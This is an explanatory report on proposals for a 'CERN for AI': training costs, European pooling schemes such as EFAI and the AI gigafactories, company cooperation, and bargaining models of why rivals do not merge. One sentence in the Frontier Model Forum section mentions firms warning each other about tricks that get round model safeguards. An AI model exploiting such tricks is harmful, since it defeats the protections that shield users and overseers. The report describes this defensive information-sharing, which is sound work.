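# Joint international projects to build advanced AI: why they are rare and what their prospects are

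## What would it mean for countries to build advanced AI together?

A joint international project to build advanced AI is an organisation through which several countries, with or without companies, develop AI models together. As of December 2026, no such organisation has produced a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies in the United States and China build the frontier models. Scientists, politicians and company heads have proposed joint projects since at least 2017, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. These proposals differ greatly, and knowing what goes into a model and how much of it countries could share helps to tell them apart.

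### What a frontier model takes

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, developers run text, code, images and other data through the model while a program gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model, so security comes up in almost every plan for sharing one.

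All this takes compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, linked closely enough to work as one machine, for weeks or months. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, draws up to 700 watts, or roughly double that with servers and cooling included, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts around the clock. Developers also need data, as well as researchers who know how to run training at this scale, who are scarce. Developers with enough money can buy or hire most of what they need, but not always quickly.

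Countries hold very unequal shares of what is needed to build advanced AI. According to the OECD's *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay that gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's, American firms controlled nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, while China had 15% and Europe 5%. Talent looks more evenly spread, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But a Canadian working in San Francisco would count towards the 87, and a joint project would have to get that person to move.

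### Why sharing could save money

Training is a fixed cost. Developers pay it before anyone uses the model, and the amount is the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. Running the finished model, called inference, costs more as more people use it. The OECD essay compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. It put the training cost of the leading models of late 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, with several billion expected within a few years.

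Countries can save money by building a model together because they share the cost of training it. Suppose training costs F, each use costs c, and a country's people use the model q times. A country that builds alone pays F + cq, while one in a group of n that splits the training cost evenly pays F/n + cq. Ten countries that each train a $1 billion model spend $10 billion in total, but if they train one model together, each spends $100 million. Inference costs the same either way, and each country can run its copy of the model in its own data centres, under its own laws. Even a quite wasteful joint project can save money. If committees and compromises triple the cost of training, each of ten partners still spends less than a third of what it would have spent on training alone.

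This argument has two weaknesses. Frontier models go out of date fast, so partners have to agree to pay F again for every generation. More seriously, the calculation compares building together with building alone, but most countries would never build alone and would rent access to a model instead. An American company already spreads its training costs over customers around the world, far more widely than ten governments could, so on cost alone a country does best as a customer.

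The economic case therefore holds only if renting is risky or unacceptable. The OECD essay gives three reasons to think it is: a foreign supplier can restrict or withdraw access at any time, foreign law governs what happens to the data, and developers in San Francisco or Beijing decide the model's outlook. How much a government should pay to avoid this is a political judgement, and people who agree on every figure above can still disagree about it.

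### Degrees of pooling

Pooling means putting money, compute, data or staff from several countries or companies under shared direction for a shared result. Governments can pool a little or a lot.

Countries give up least when they only exchange information, such as the results of safety tests or reports of accidents. This hardly counts as pooling, since each side continues its own work. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada set up national AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024, and the institutes soon began to sign agreements with each other, according to an essay by Elliot Jones for Chatham House, a London policy institute.

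Countries could go further by sharing safety research. Jones writes that an international body for this would need its own data centres, secure funding, and privileged access to the companies' best models and the data behind them. Access would be the difficult part, because the body would probably not own the most capable systems and would depend on companies to reveal details they would rather keep private. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the same problem for what it calls an AI Safety Project, and adds that it may be a mistake to draw safety researchers away from the companies doing frontier work. The paper distinguishes this project from a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would spread the benefits of advanced systems to countries that lack them. Because the same general-purpose systems can do harm, the collaborative would be limited in how freely it could share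 them.

Countries can also share compute. EuroHPC, a public-private consortium described in *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), pools supercomputing in Europe. Operators usually allot time on such machines in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 of these chips, which provide about 17 million GPU-hours a month. If a dozen research groups split that evenly, each gets the equivalent of 2,000 chips. Dividing the machine makes sharing easy because the groups don't have to agree on what to build, but it leaves each of them with far too little compute for a frontier model.

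To train one model jointly, the partners have to put all the chips on a single job. They must also agree on which data and languages to include, what the model should refuse to do, and who keeps the weights. BigScience, an open research collaboration inspired by CERN, did this on a modest scale when it produced the language model BLOOM (*Sovereign Large Language Models*, 2025).

Federated learning removes part of the difficulty. Each data centre uses its own data to work out changes to the model's weights and shares only those changes, so the data never leaves the country. France's supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol have agreed to work on this, and the OECD essay cites their plan as proof that worries about sensitive data need not stop a joint project. That seems right, but the partners still end up with one set of weights, and somebody still has to decide what the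 model is for.

The fullest form of collaboration would merge all frontier work by countries and companies into one exclusive project. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues for exploring this, and his *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent. A scheme published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, would put all frontier training runs in one facility. To enforce exclusivity, it would allow large chip imports only to countries that accept verifiable limits on how they use compute, and a monitoring agency would supervise how the facility shares out its models.

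A jointly trained model and a merged project may involve the same kind of data centre and staff, but their effects on everyone else are nearly opposite. If a group of middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with substantial wealth, talent or industry) trains a frontier model together, it adds one frontier developer to the world. A merger would leave only one in total, and it works only if today's leading companies give up their own programmes.

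### What people have meant by a "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. It found at least four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to the companies, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to secure computing capacity for Europe, and a joint project that builds frontier models. These meanings involve different degrees of pooling, and each became prominent at a different time.

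The earliest proposals were for a counterweight to company research. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a dated list of texts on the idea, goes back to the report of a United Nations summit in June 2017 and an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus in the *New York Times* that July. Marcus argued, in Steven Hill's summary in *Why we need a CERN for AI* (2018), that nobody was in a position to do groundbreaking research. University laboratories were too small, because a machine that really reads would need expertise from several subfields, each of them a lifetime of work. Company laboratories had the resources but spent them on advertising and on monitoring content. Marcus wanted an international consortium to do basic research for the public good. The German computer scientist Philipp Slusallek made a related case in January 2018, with the Human Genome Project as the model. Neither proposed anything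 like today's frontier models, which did not yet exist.

CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, campaigned for the idea. Its founders wanted a central hub with a network of research clusters around it, according to Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects*. They wanted this because European researchers were scattered, had no common priorities, and lacked the hardware to keep up with the United States and China. Board members Irgens and Hoos asked for a centre "publicly funded and responsible to the public". Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the German non-profit LAION, told the news site Sifted that the world's governments should pay for and build an AI supercomputer.

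Other European researchers disliked the label. A rival network, ELLIS, was seeking money for a decentralised scheme modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, and Rüland reports its members' objection that a particle collider has to stand in one place while computing power does not. They had an interest in saying so, with both groups after the same limited funds. The point holds for most AI research. It is weaker for a frontier training run, where the chips have to work as one machine. (The molecular biology laboratory, Rüland notes, had once been promoted as a CERN for biology.)

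By 2023, people worried about dangerous AI had adopted the "CERN for AI" label. In October of that year, Marcus welcomed growing support for similar ideas from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*. Jones reports for Chatham House that some supporters wanted an institution that would work only on safety and leave others to build AI systems. It would produce tests of how robust models are, tools for auditing them, and data for finding harmful biases, because these supporters thought private companies would supply too little of this work.

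In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council in which Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* took this as an endorsement of a CERN for AI, though her words could describe a grant fund as well as a giant data centre. The Brussels think tank wanted the most ambitious version. Its *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, published under the name International Centre for Future Generations, criticised earlier proposals for staying within science and academia, and called for an institute able to produce "world-leading trustworthy AI models". *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, makes that case at length.

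A narrower option, an institute for using AI in scientific research, would be a fifth meaning. A Commission source told Science|Business, a news service on research policy, that the institute could start as a pilot and grow from 2028. Meanwhile, CLAIRE and a robotics association were asking for €100 billion over six years.

In February 2025 the Commission announced a public-private partnership to build "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. Hogan (2025), in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, reported the comparison with CERN and some experts' doubts that the plan would be enough. The original campaigners were more critical. A Science|Business opinion piece, *The European Commission is playing with words*, denied that any of the Commission's initiatives contained a CERN for AI, because the real CERN rests on a treaty, takes only public money and answers to no company. A year later,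 Hoos and Irgens, in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), were still warning against a "diluted or repackaged" version. The campaigners' objection to the name is fair, but it does not show that AI needs those features of CERN.

The best-known recent use of the CERN comparison came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked him whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He said "I think so" and described an old hope, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), that as artificial general intelligence drew near, the best minds in the world would take "the final steps" together in "an international CERN equivalent for AI", with philosophers, social scientists and economists alongside the engineers. That arrangement is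 close to a full merger. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world accepted at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

A joint AI project could mean European governments buying chips together for their own firms, or rival companies ceasing to compete and finishing the most powerful systems together. These are so different that an argument for or against one has little bearing on the other. At a public debate titled *CERN for AI* in July 2025, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy asked whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or a way of sharing costs, and who should take part. Assessing any proposal requires asking who would pool what, with whom and for what purpose.

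## How much do countries and companies pool today?

No group of countries has produced a frontier model, so the common complaint that countries and companies hardly pool anything in AI is right about frontier models. But European governments do share supercomputers and research budgets, and in December 2026 seven of them launched a joint laboratory. Much of the money in these schemes has only been promised, so it is easy to overstate the total.

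### Who has the compute and the money

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute. If everyone else, including Europe, Japan, India, Canada and the Gulf states, put all their chips into one project, it would have about a tenth of the world's AI compute, or a seventh of what American firms control. These figures are from the OECD essay and describe October 2025. That would be ample for a training run, but the chips belong to thousands of owners who already use them for other things.

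Company spending is just as lopsided. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Most of this pays for data centres and chips, although Amazon's figure also covers warehouses and other equipment. Much of the hardware will run models for customers, so these sums far exceed the price of training one frontier model. They are still a useful comparison for the public schemes below. At the midpoint of its range, Alphabet would spend about $490 million a day.

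### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest governments have come so far to a joint project. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, during a technology summit in Paris. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it will be a non-profit. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

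Telecompaper puts the initial funding at over €1 billion. Most of it comes from private partners, whose initial commitment is €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, according to Libnanews. Alphabet spends about €1 billion every two and a half days.

The governments mainly contribute time on their supercomputers. *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (Le Fil IA, 2026) gives a figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year. AI agents write that site's articles, in this case from a report by the French outlet FrenchWeb, so the figure may be unreliable. That much time would keep about 11,400 chips running all year, roughly half as many as Germany's Jupiter supercomputer alone has.

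This computing time could be worth more than the private money. Assuming, for scale, that a GPU-hour rents for €2, the allotment is worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years. But its usefulness depends on how the laboratory receives it. A block of 11,400 chips on one machine could train a large model, while the same hours split across several countries' machines would suit many small experiments.

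The seven governments have agreed to set up the laboratory, and their private partners have named a sum. But Paperjam's *IA*, an article in a Luxembourg business magazine, reports that each state's exact commitment remains to be settled. The project already has an advisory committee, which includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

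Accounts differ on whether EFAI plans to train frontier models. Telecompaper says the laboratory will work on them, while Le Fil IA says it will study new architectures (basic designs for AI models), such as models of the physical world. A laboratory could do both, but each would require using compute differently. It would have to put most of its compute into a few very large training runs to match the leading companies, whereas looking for a new design would involve many smaller runs, most of which would fail.

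The project's history suggests that it has become less ambitious. An earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission had the same initials, but the F stood for "Frontier". The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* quotes the plan's aim to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI" and says that the project was to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. EFAI is very probably the same project under a new name. If so, five more member states have joined, but it has fallen behind the earlier plan, which was to launch in the first quarter of 2026.

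The delay matters because frontier models keep getting more expensive. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that development costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a nine-month delay multiplies the cost by about two and a half. Rising costs are also a reason to explore new architectures, since a laboratory that can't outspend Google may do better to look for a method that needs less compute. But EFAI plans to do open research, so American and Chinese companies could read about any such method too, and they have more chips to run it on. The earlier plan partly addressed this problem by proposing to hand promising work to new European companies once "private capital can take over".

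On this evidence, EFAI is mainly a research laboratory. It may train large models to test its ideas, but neither its compute nor its stated aims show that it will try to match the leading companies' systems.

### Other European efforts

Europe's firmest commitment to pool resources is in hardware. The supercomputing partnership EuroHPC and six countries are jointly paying for LUMI-AI, a €388 million machine in Finland that has already been ordered. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French state-owned company Bull will build it with chips from the American firm AMD.

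LUMI-AI is part of a larger programme of "AI factories", public supercomputers that researchers and companies can use to train their own models. European countries pool substantial sums for this programme. The EU and its member states had committed €10 billion to it by February 2025, according to Science Business. However, the programme divides its machines among many users. Von der Leyen said she wanted developers to compete on "how innovative they are" rather than on their access to chips. Supporting many developers in this way works against putting every chip on one model.

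In July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid to build seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that each would be about four times as powerful as the EU's current data centres, and that the seven together would more than double the capacity of the existing network of 19.

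The headline figure for this plan is €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion per site. The EU is offering €10 billion, and the Commission hopes to attract the other €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, puts the sum committed at only about €1 billion. The two accounts are compatible if the EU's offer includes money that later budgets have yet to supply. In that case, about a thirtieth of the €30 billion was firm when bidding opened.

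Even at full size, the gigafactories would pool less than their name suggests. Public money from many countries would help pay for them, but companies would build them, and the plan doesn't include a shared model. Stan also points out that the chips would be American. Europe would get more control over who uses the machines and under which laws, but it would still depend on a foreign supplier for the most important part.

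In September 2026, 19 EU countries launched an industrial AI project called IPCEI-AI. Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, reports that over €10 billion is to go into European industrial technologies. An IPCEI, or Important Project of Common European Interest, lets governments subsidise companies in ways EU competition rules would otherwise restrict. The companies have to work together across borders, but each government normally subsidises its own companies, so the €10 billion is closer to 19 coordinated budgets than to a common fund.

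IPCEI-AI includes model building. *IPCEI AI Value Chain* (2026), a document from the Dutch government's enterprise agency, RVO, lists a "sovereign foundation model" among the areas of work, alongside industry-specific models, data processing and an open platform. A foundation model is a general model that others adapt to their own uses. Each government funds its own companies, so the foundation model work could produce one shared model or several national ones.

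Other groups exist mainly to train models together. OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, brings together 20 European universities, companies and supercomputing centres to train open language models for Europe's languages. Its €37.4 million budget is too small for a frontier model, but its members share data, staff and machine time. In June 2026 a consortium called EUROPA won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a Commission competition to train a large model on EuroHPC's supercomputers. A competition like this avoids the usual problem with shared machines, because the Commission gives one team a large block of time. This arrangement is closer than the gigafactories to what people usually mean by building a model together, although it involves far less money.

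The Commission also coordinates research through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes as a distributed network with €107 million from the EU's research budget. RAISE helps scientists use AI in their own fields, so the money supports many separate projects.

At the Paris summit, the European companies Siemens, SAP, Nokia, Ericsson, Mistral, BMW, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML pledged eight joint projects. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) describes a related plan for a privately funded centre that would design chips for robotics, defence, aerospace and cars, and produce its first designs by 2028. Supporters expect the projects to add €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP between 2030 and 2035, but Kitson reports that the companies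 have no final plan for funding them.

An earlier plan gives reason to treat such pledges with caution. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which was to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Of this, €150 billion was to come from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of about 70 financial, technology and industrial companies led by an American venture capital firm. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about progress, EU officials declined to be interviewed. A spokeswoman for the group wrote that its investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion" and gave no further details. Some of that money may well have gone into European AI since, but companies that invest separately in their own businesses are not pooling their money.

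Even if every promise were kept, the gigafactories, IPCEI-AI and EFAI would together be worth about €41 billion ($47 billion) over several years. Alphabet alone planned to spend nearly four times as much in 2026, so the critics are right about scale.

### Efforts that reach beyond Europe

The Trillion Parameter Consortium, which started in 2023, is a worldwide network of laboratories, universities and companies that build large AI models for science. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States helped found it, and its members include Japan's RIKEN institute, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and chip companies such as Intel and Nvidia. The members exchange methods, prepare scientific data and try to avoid duplicating each other's work.

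This is real cooperation between countries that also compete, and it probably works because the members risk little. Each laboratory keeps its own machines and budget, and a model for materials science or biology is less commercially valuable than a general assistant. In practice, the consortium is mainly a forum for projects that its members staff and pay for themselves, rather than an effort to build the one giant shared model its name suggests.

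The United States launched Pax Silica, a larger diplomatic effort, in December 2025 with allies including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Singapore and Australia. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in the following months. The members want secure supplies of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and less reliance on countries they consider risky, in practice mostly China. They coordinate policy and investment but have no plan to train a model together.

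For a middle power, Pax Silica may compete with a joint project, because a country that gets reliable access to American chips and models has less reason to pay for an alternative. But membership doesn't give it a say in how American companies build their models, or protect it if a later American government changes the terms.

### What companies share, and what they keep

The leading companies share some information about safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people who misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. For example, if one company finds a trick that gets round its safeguards, it can warn the others before it works on them too.

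Warnings like these are easy to share because they reveal little about how a company trains its models. They also help everyone, since an accident at one company could bring regulation on all of them. The Forum also helped set up a fund of over $10 million for independent safety research, which is tiny compared with its members' other spending.

Companies sometimes offer resources to public research as well. Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others made pledges to RAISE in October 2026. These contributions can be access to models, computing capacity, software licences or data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). In the same month Nvidia promised $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reports that Nvidia will contribute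 computing time through its own cloud partners, and that nobody had yet agreed the details. Both contributions are useful to researchers, but they are also good marketing for the donors, since scientists who build their work on a company's tools may later buy more of them.

Money crosses borders much more freely than technology does. Japan's SoftBank has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft put $1.5 billion into G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in 2024, and the Dutch company ASML put €1.3 billion into France's Mistral in 2025. Such investors own part of the company and may get a board seat, but they don't normally get its model weights, and their governments get no direct say in what it builds.

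Companies also build data centres with foreign partners. OpenAI and several partners are building a large one in Abu Dhabi with G42, called Stargate UAE. The host country supplies land, electricity and much of the money, and in return it gets jobs and computing capacity nearby. The facility is less of a joint project than it may appear, because the American partners still develop the models and the American government decides which chips may leave the United States.

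Rival companies even rent compute from each other. Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Google's chips, while Google develops competing models. Under their service contract, Anthropic pays for the chips and keeps the models.

Some developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and adapt them. This arguably helps other countries more than most of the schemes above, because a government can run a published model in its own data centres without paying to train it. But it isn't pooling, because the developer alone decides what to train and can stop publishing at any time.

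The leading companies don't share what a joint project would need most. They don't combine their chips for a shared training run or put their best researchers under common direction. They also keep private the weights of their strongest models and most of the data and methods used to build them.

### The efforts compared

| Effort | Who takes part | What they pool | How much | Is a jointly trained model the aim? |
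|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Seven European states, the Commission and private partners | Supercomputer time, private money, research staff | Over €1 billion announced, about €800 million of it private; a reported 100 million GPU-hours a year; states' shares not settled | Possibly; research on new architectures seems to come first |
| LUMI-AI | EuroHPC and six countries | One supercomputer | €388 million, ordered | No; many users share the machine |
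| AI gigafactories | The EU, governments and companies that win bids | Public and private money for data centres | €30 billion sought, about €1 billion committed | No |
| IPCEI-AI | 19 EU countries and their companies | Coordinated national subsidies | Over €10 billion planned | In part; one area of work is a foundation model |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | The EUROPA consortium | Skills and public supercomputer time | A large block of computing time | Yes |
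| OpenEuroLLM | 20 European organisations | Data, staff and machine time | €37.4 million | Yes, well below the frontier |
| RAISE | The Commission, researchers and donors | Research money, tools and data | €107 million, plus donations in kind | No |
| Eight-company projects | Siemens, SAP, Nokia, Ericsson, Mistral, BMW, Airbus and ASML | Industrial projects | No final funding plan | No sign of one so far |
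| Trillion Parameter Consortium | Laboratories, universities and companies worldwide | Methods, scientific data and expertise | Members use their own budgets | Sometimes, for scientific models |
| Pax Silica | The United States and allied or friendly countries | Policy on supply chains | No budget for a shared model | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading American AI companies | Safety information | A research fund of over $10 million | No |

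## Why do the leading companies and the two leading countries not pool?

The leading companies warn each other about safety problems and rent each other chips, but each trains its own models. The United States and China don't train models together either. In both cases the main reason is probably that whoever is ahead expects to do better alone.

### When it pays to join

A party gains from pooling only if its share of the joint value, less its share of the cost, exceeds what it expects alone. In symbols, it should join if

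sV − tC > A

where V is the value of the joint result, C is the cost of the project, s and t are the party's shares of each, and A is what it expects from going alone.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each spends 20. The leader has a 75% chance of winning, so its expected gain is 75 − 20 = 55. The follower's is 25 − 20 = 5. If they merge, they are sure of the prize and pay the 20 only once, which leaves 80 to share.

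| | Leader gets | Follower gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| They merge and split equally | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| They merge and the leader gets more | 65 | 15 | 80 |

An equal merger saves 20 in total, but the leader would lose 15, so it refuses. It would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning alone were below 60%. Equal partnerships are therefore easier between rivals who are close together or can't tell who is ahead.

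The leader's answer also depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose racing could cause a disaster that destroys the prize, and merging would remove that risk. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the leader expects only 40 from competing (75 × 0.8 − 20), the same as from an equal merger. A leader who puts the chance at 2% will still refuse, and one who puts it at 30% should accept. Two company heads who differ only in this estimate could therefore disagree about merging.

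### Why they don't agree on an unequal split

Any split that gives the leader between 55 and 75 is better for both sides than competing. So the leader's strength explains why it refuses an equal split, but not why the two sides fail to agree on an unequal one.

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war. Both sides lose lives and money when they fight, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war, even when one is much stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail. States have private information about their strength and a reason to bluff about it, and they can't guarantee that they will keep a bargain.

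Fearon's example of private information is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. The two estimates add up to more than 100%, so at least one was wrong. Similarly incompatible estimates could prevent the merger above. Suppose the follower has secretly made a discovery and now believes it has a 50% chance, while the leader still puts its own chance at 75%. The follower wants at least 30 and the leader at least 55, a total of 85, but they have only 80 to share.

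The follower could try to prove its discovery, but showing how it works would give it away. Japan had the same problem, because explaining its war plans to the Russians would have made the plans less likely to succeed. The problem may be easier to reduce in AI than in war, because an independent tester can confirm how well a model performs without revealing how its developer trained it.

The lack of binding commitments is harder to deal with. To build a model together, the leader has to share its training methods early, and it can't take them back. Suppose they agree that the leader gets 65 and the follower 15, the leader hands over its methods, and the follower draws level. If the follower then left, it would have an even chance of winning alone and an expected payoff of 30, so it can demand at least 30 to stay. That leaves the leader with at most 50, less than the 55 it started with, so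 a leader who foresees this won't sign.

Fearon finds this problem wherever states bargain over things that are sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because Stalin could have used them to press for more, and the two fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and also treats commitment as the more serious difficulty. The problem is milder for companies, since two American firms can write a contract and go to court, while no court can make the United States or China keep such a promise.

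Brundage suggests getting around this with small steps. One company could allot 1% of its compute to the project, another could match it, the first could go to 3%, and so on. Companies or countries could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined. Fearon's analysis gives small steps some support, because he finds that war over strategic territory is possible only when even the smallest transfer would cause a sudden shift in power. Partners can hand over compute a little at a time, but they can't easily share an important training method that way, because once the other side's engineers understand it, they have all of it.

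Cooperating in small steps also depends on the threat of retaliation, since a partner that cheats would lose later contributions. Fearon points out that this fails when a single betrayal can eliminate the victim. People who expect the first very advanced AI system to settle the contest for good therefore have reason to doubt that building trust gradually would work.

Fearon also considers stakes that are hard to divide, but finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually compensate each other in some other way. Most of what an AI project produces is easy to divide, since partners can share revenue and each can run its own copy of the model. Control is harder, because only one party can hold a majority of the votes. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a research note, accepts this and would give the United States 52% of the votes and equity in a project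 with its allies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people.)

The Forethought note also lists ways to make the United States more likely to join an international project. Allies could share the costs and guarantee chip supplies if it joins, or threaten to withhold the machines that chip factories need if it goes alone. The note acknowledges that many of these threats seem unlikely today, and its author has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing it.

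Even when a good split exists, each party may hold out for a larger share. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can enforce an agreement more easily but also bargain harder over its terms. If the founding shares of an AI project would determine who profits from it for decades, a few extra percent are worth a long delay. A leader that expects its lead to grow has even less reason to settle quickly.

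### How much rivals care about who gains more

So far we have assumed that each party cares only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defends the realist view that states also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others, because a partner may later become an enemy. Lieshout quotes his prediction that a state will stay out, pull out or commit very little if it expects its partners to gain more. Grieco thinks this happens even when the state itself would gain a lot.

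Agreement is harder, but in the example still possible, if each side cares about the gap between them as much as about its own payoff. When they compete, the leader is 50 ahead. A split of 65 and 15 keeps the gap at 50 and leaves both richer, so both should still accept it. But the leader's share must now be between about 62 and 68 for both to agree, whereas without that concern it could be anywhere between 55 and 75. With a range this narrow, a small misjudgement of each other's strength is enough to prevent a deal.

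*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) concludes that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation between two rivals but matters much less among more than two. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) ties this concern to the constraints that states face rather than to a fixed attitude. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell overlooked other reasons to worry about relative gains (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993).

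On any of these views, relative gains should matter a great deal between the United States and China. The two countries hold most of the world's AI compute, and each fears that the other could turn a lead into military power. The concern should be weaker among a dozen middle powers, and among American companies, which compete hard but can't attack each other.

### What keeps the companies apart

The leading companies can raise enough money to work alone. Training a frontier model costs a small fraction of what Alphabet planned to spend in 2026, so sharing that cost would save such a company little compared with what it hopes to win. In the example, if each effort cost 2 instead of 20, a merger would save only 2, which is hardly enough to justify merging. Investors have also paid for a chance at the whole prize and would want compensation for a smaller share.

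To pool their work, companies would also have to reveal their trade secrets. Brundage observes that a new capability at one company fairly often surprises the others, which suggests that each knows things the rest don't. Their combined knowledge would be worth more than any one company's, but each could lose an advantage by sharing what only it knows. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because staff often move between companies and take what they know with them.

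Competition law limits the agreements that rival companies can make. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the government can challenge mergers that would substantially reduce competition. The European Union has similar rules. Brundage, who is not a lawyer, suspects that companies would need special permission for at least parts of a joint project, since the law makes no exception for safety.

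How much antitrust law discourages pooling depends on what the companies want to share. American courts weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition, and under a 1984 act, companies that notify the government of a research venture risk smaller damages if they are sued. The EU automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. Joint safety tests would probably be acceptable under both systems. A merger of the leading developers, or an agreement to slow down together, would be much closer to what these laws are meant to prevent.

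Governments can make exceptions to competition law. Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can approve agreements between companies and give the companies a defence against competition claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Competition law is therefore unlikely to stop a project that the American government wants, though it could well stop one that only the companies want.

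Personal rivalry also makes pooling harder. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements about how to develop AI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later started a competitor and sued OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. Better relations might have made a merger easier, but the financial reasons for staying separate would have remained.

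In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is losing, which is when it would benefit most from a merger.

### What keeps the United States and China apart

In September 2026, just after a summit in Washington with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump told reporters why he rejected combining US and Chinese AI efforts. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

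A lead in AI matters more because the technology has military value. A model that finds security flaws in software can help a country defend its own networks or attack another's, and both partners in a joint project would have the model. Brundage would limit a joint project to civilian uses, but he calls the military question one of the hardest parts of his plan and isn't sure of the answer.

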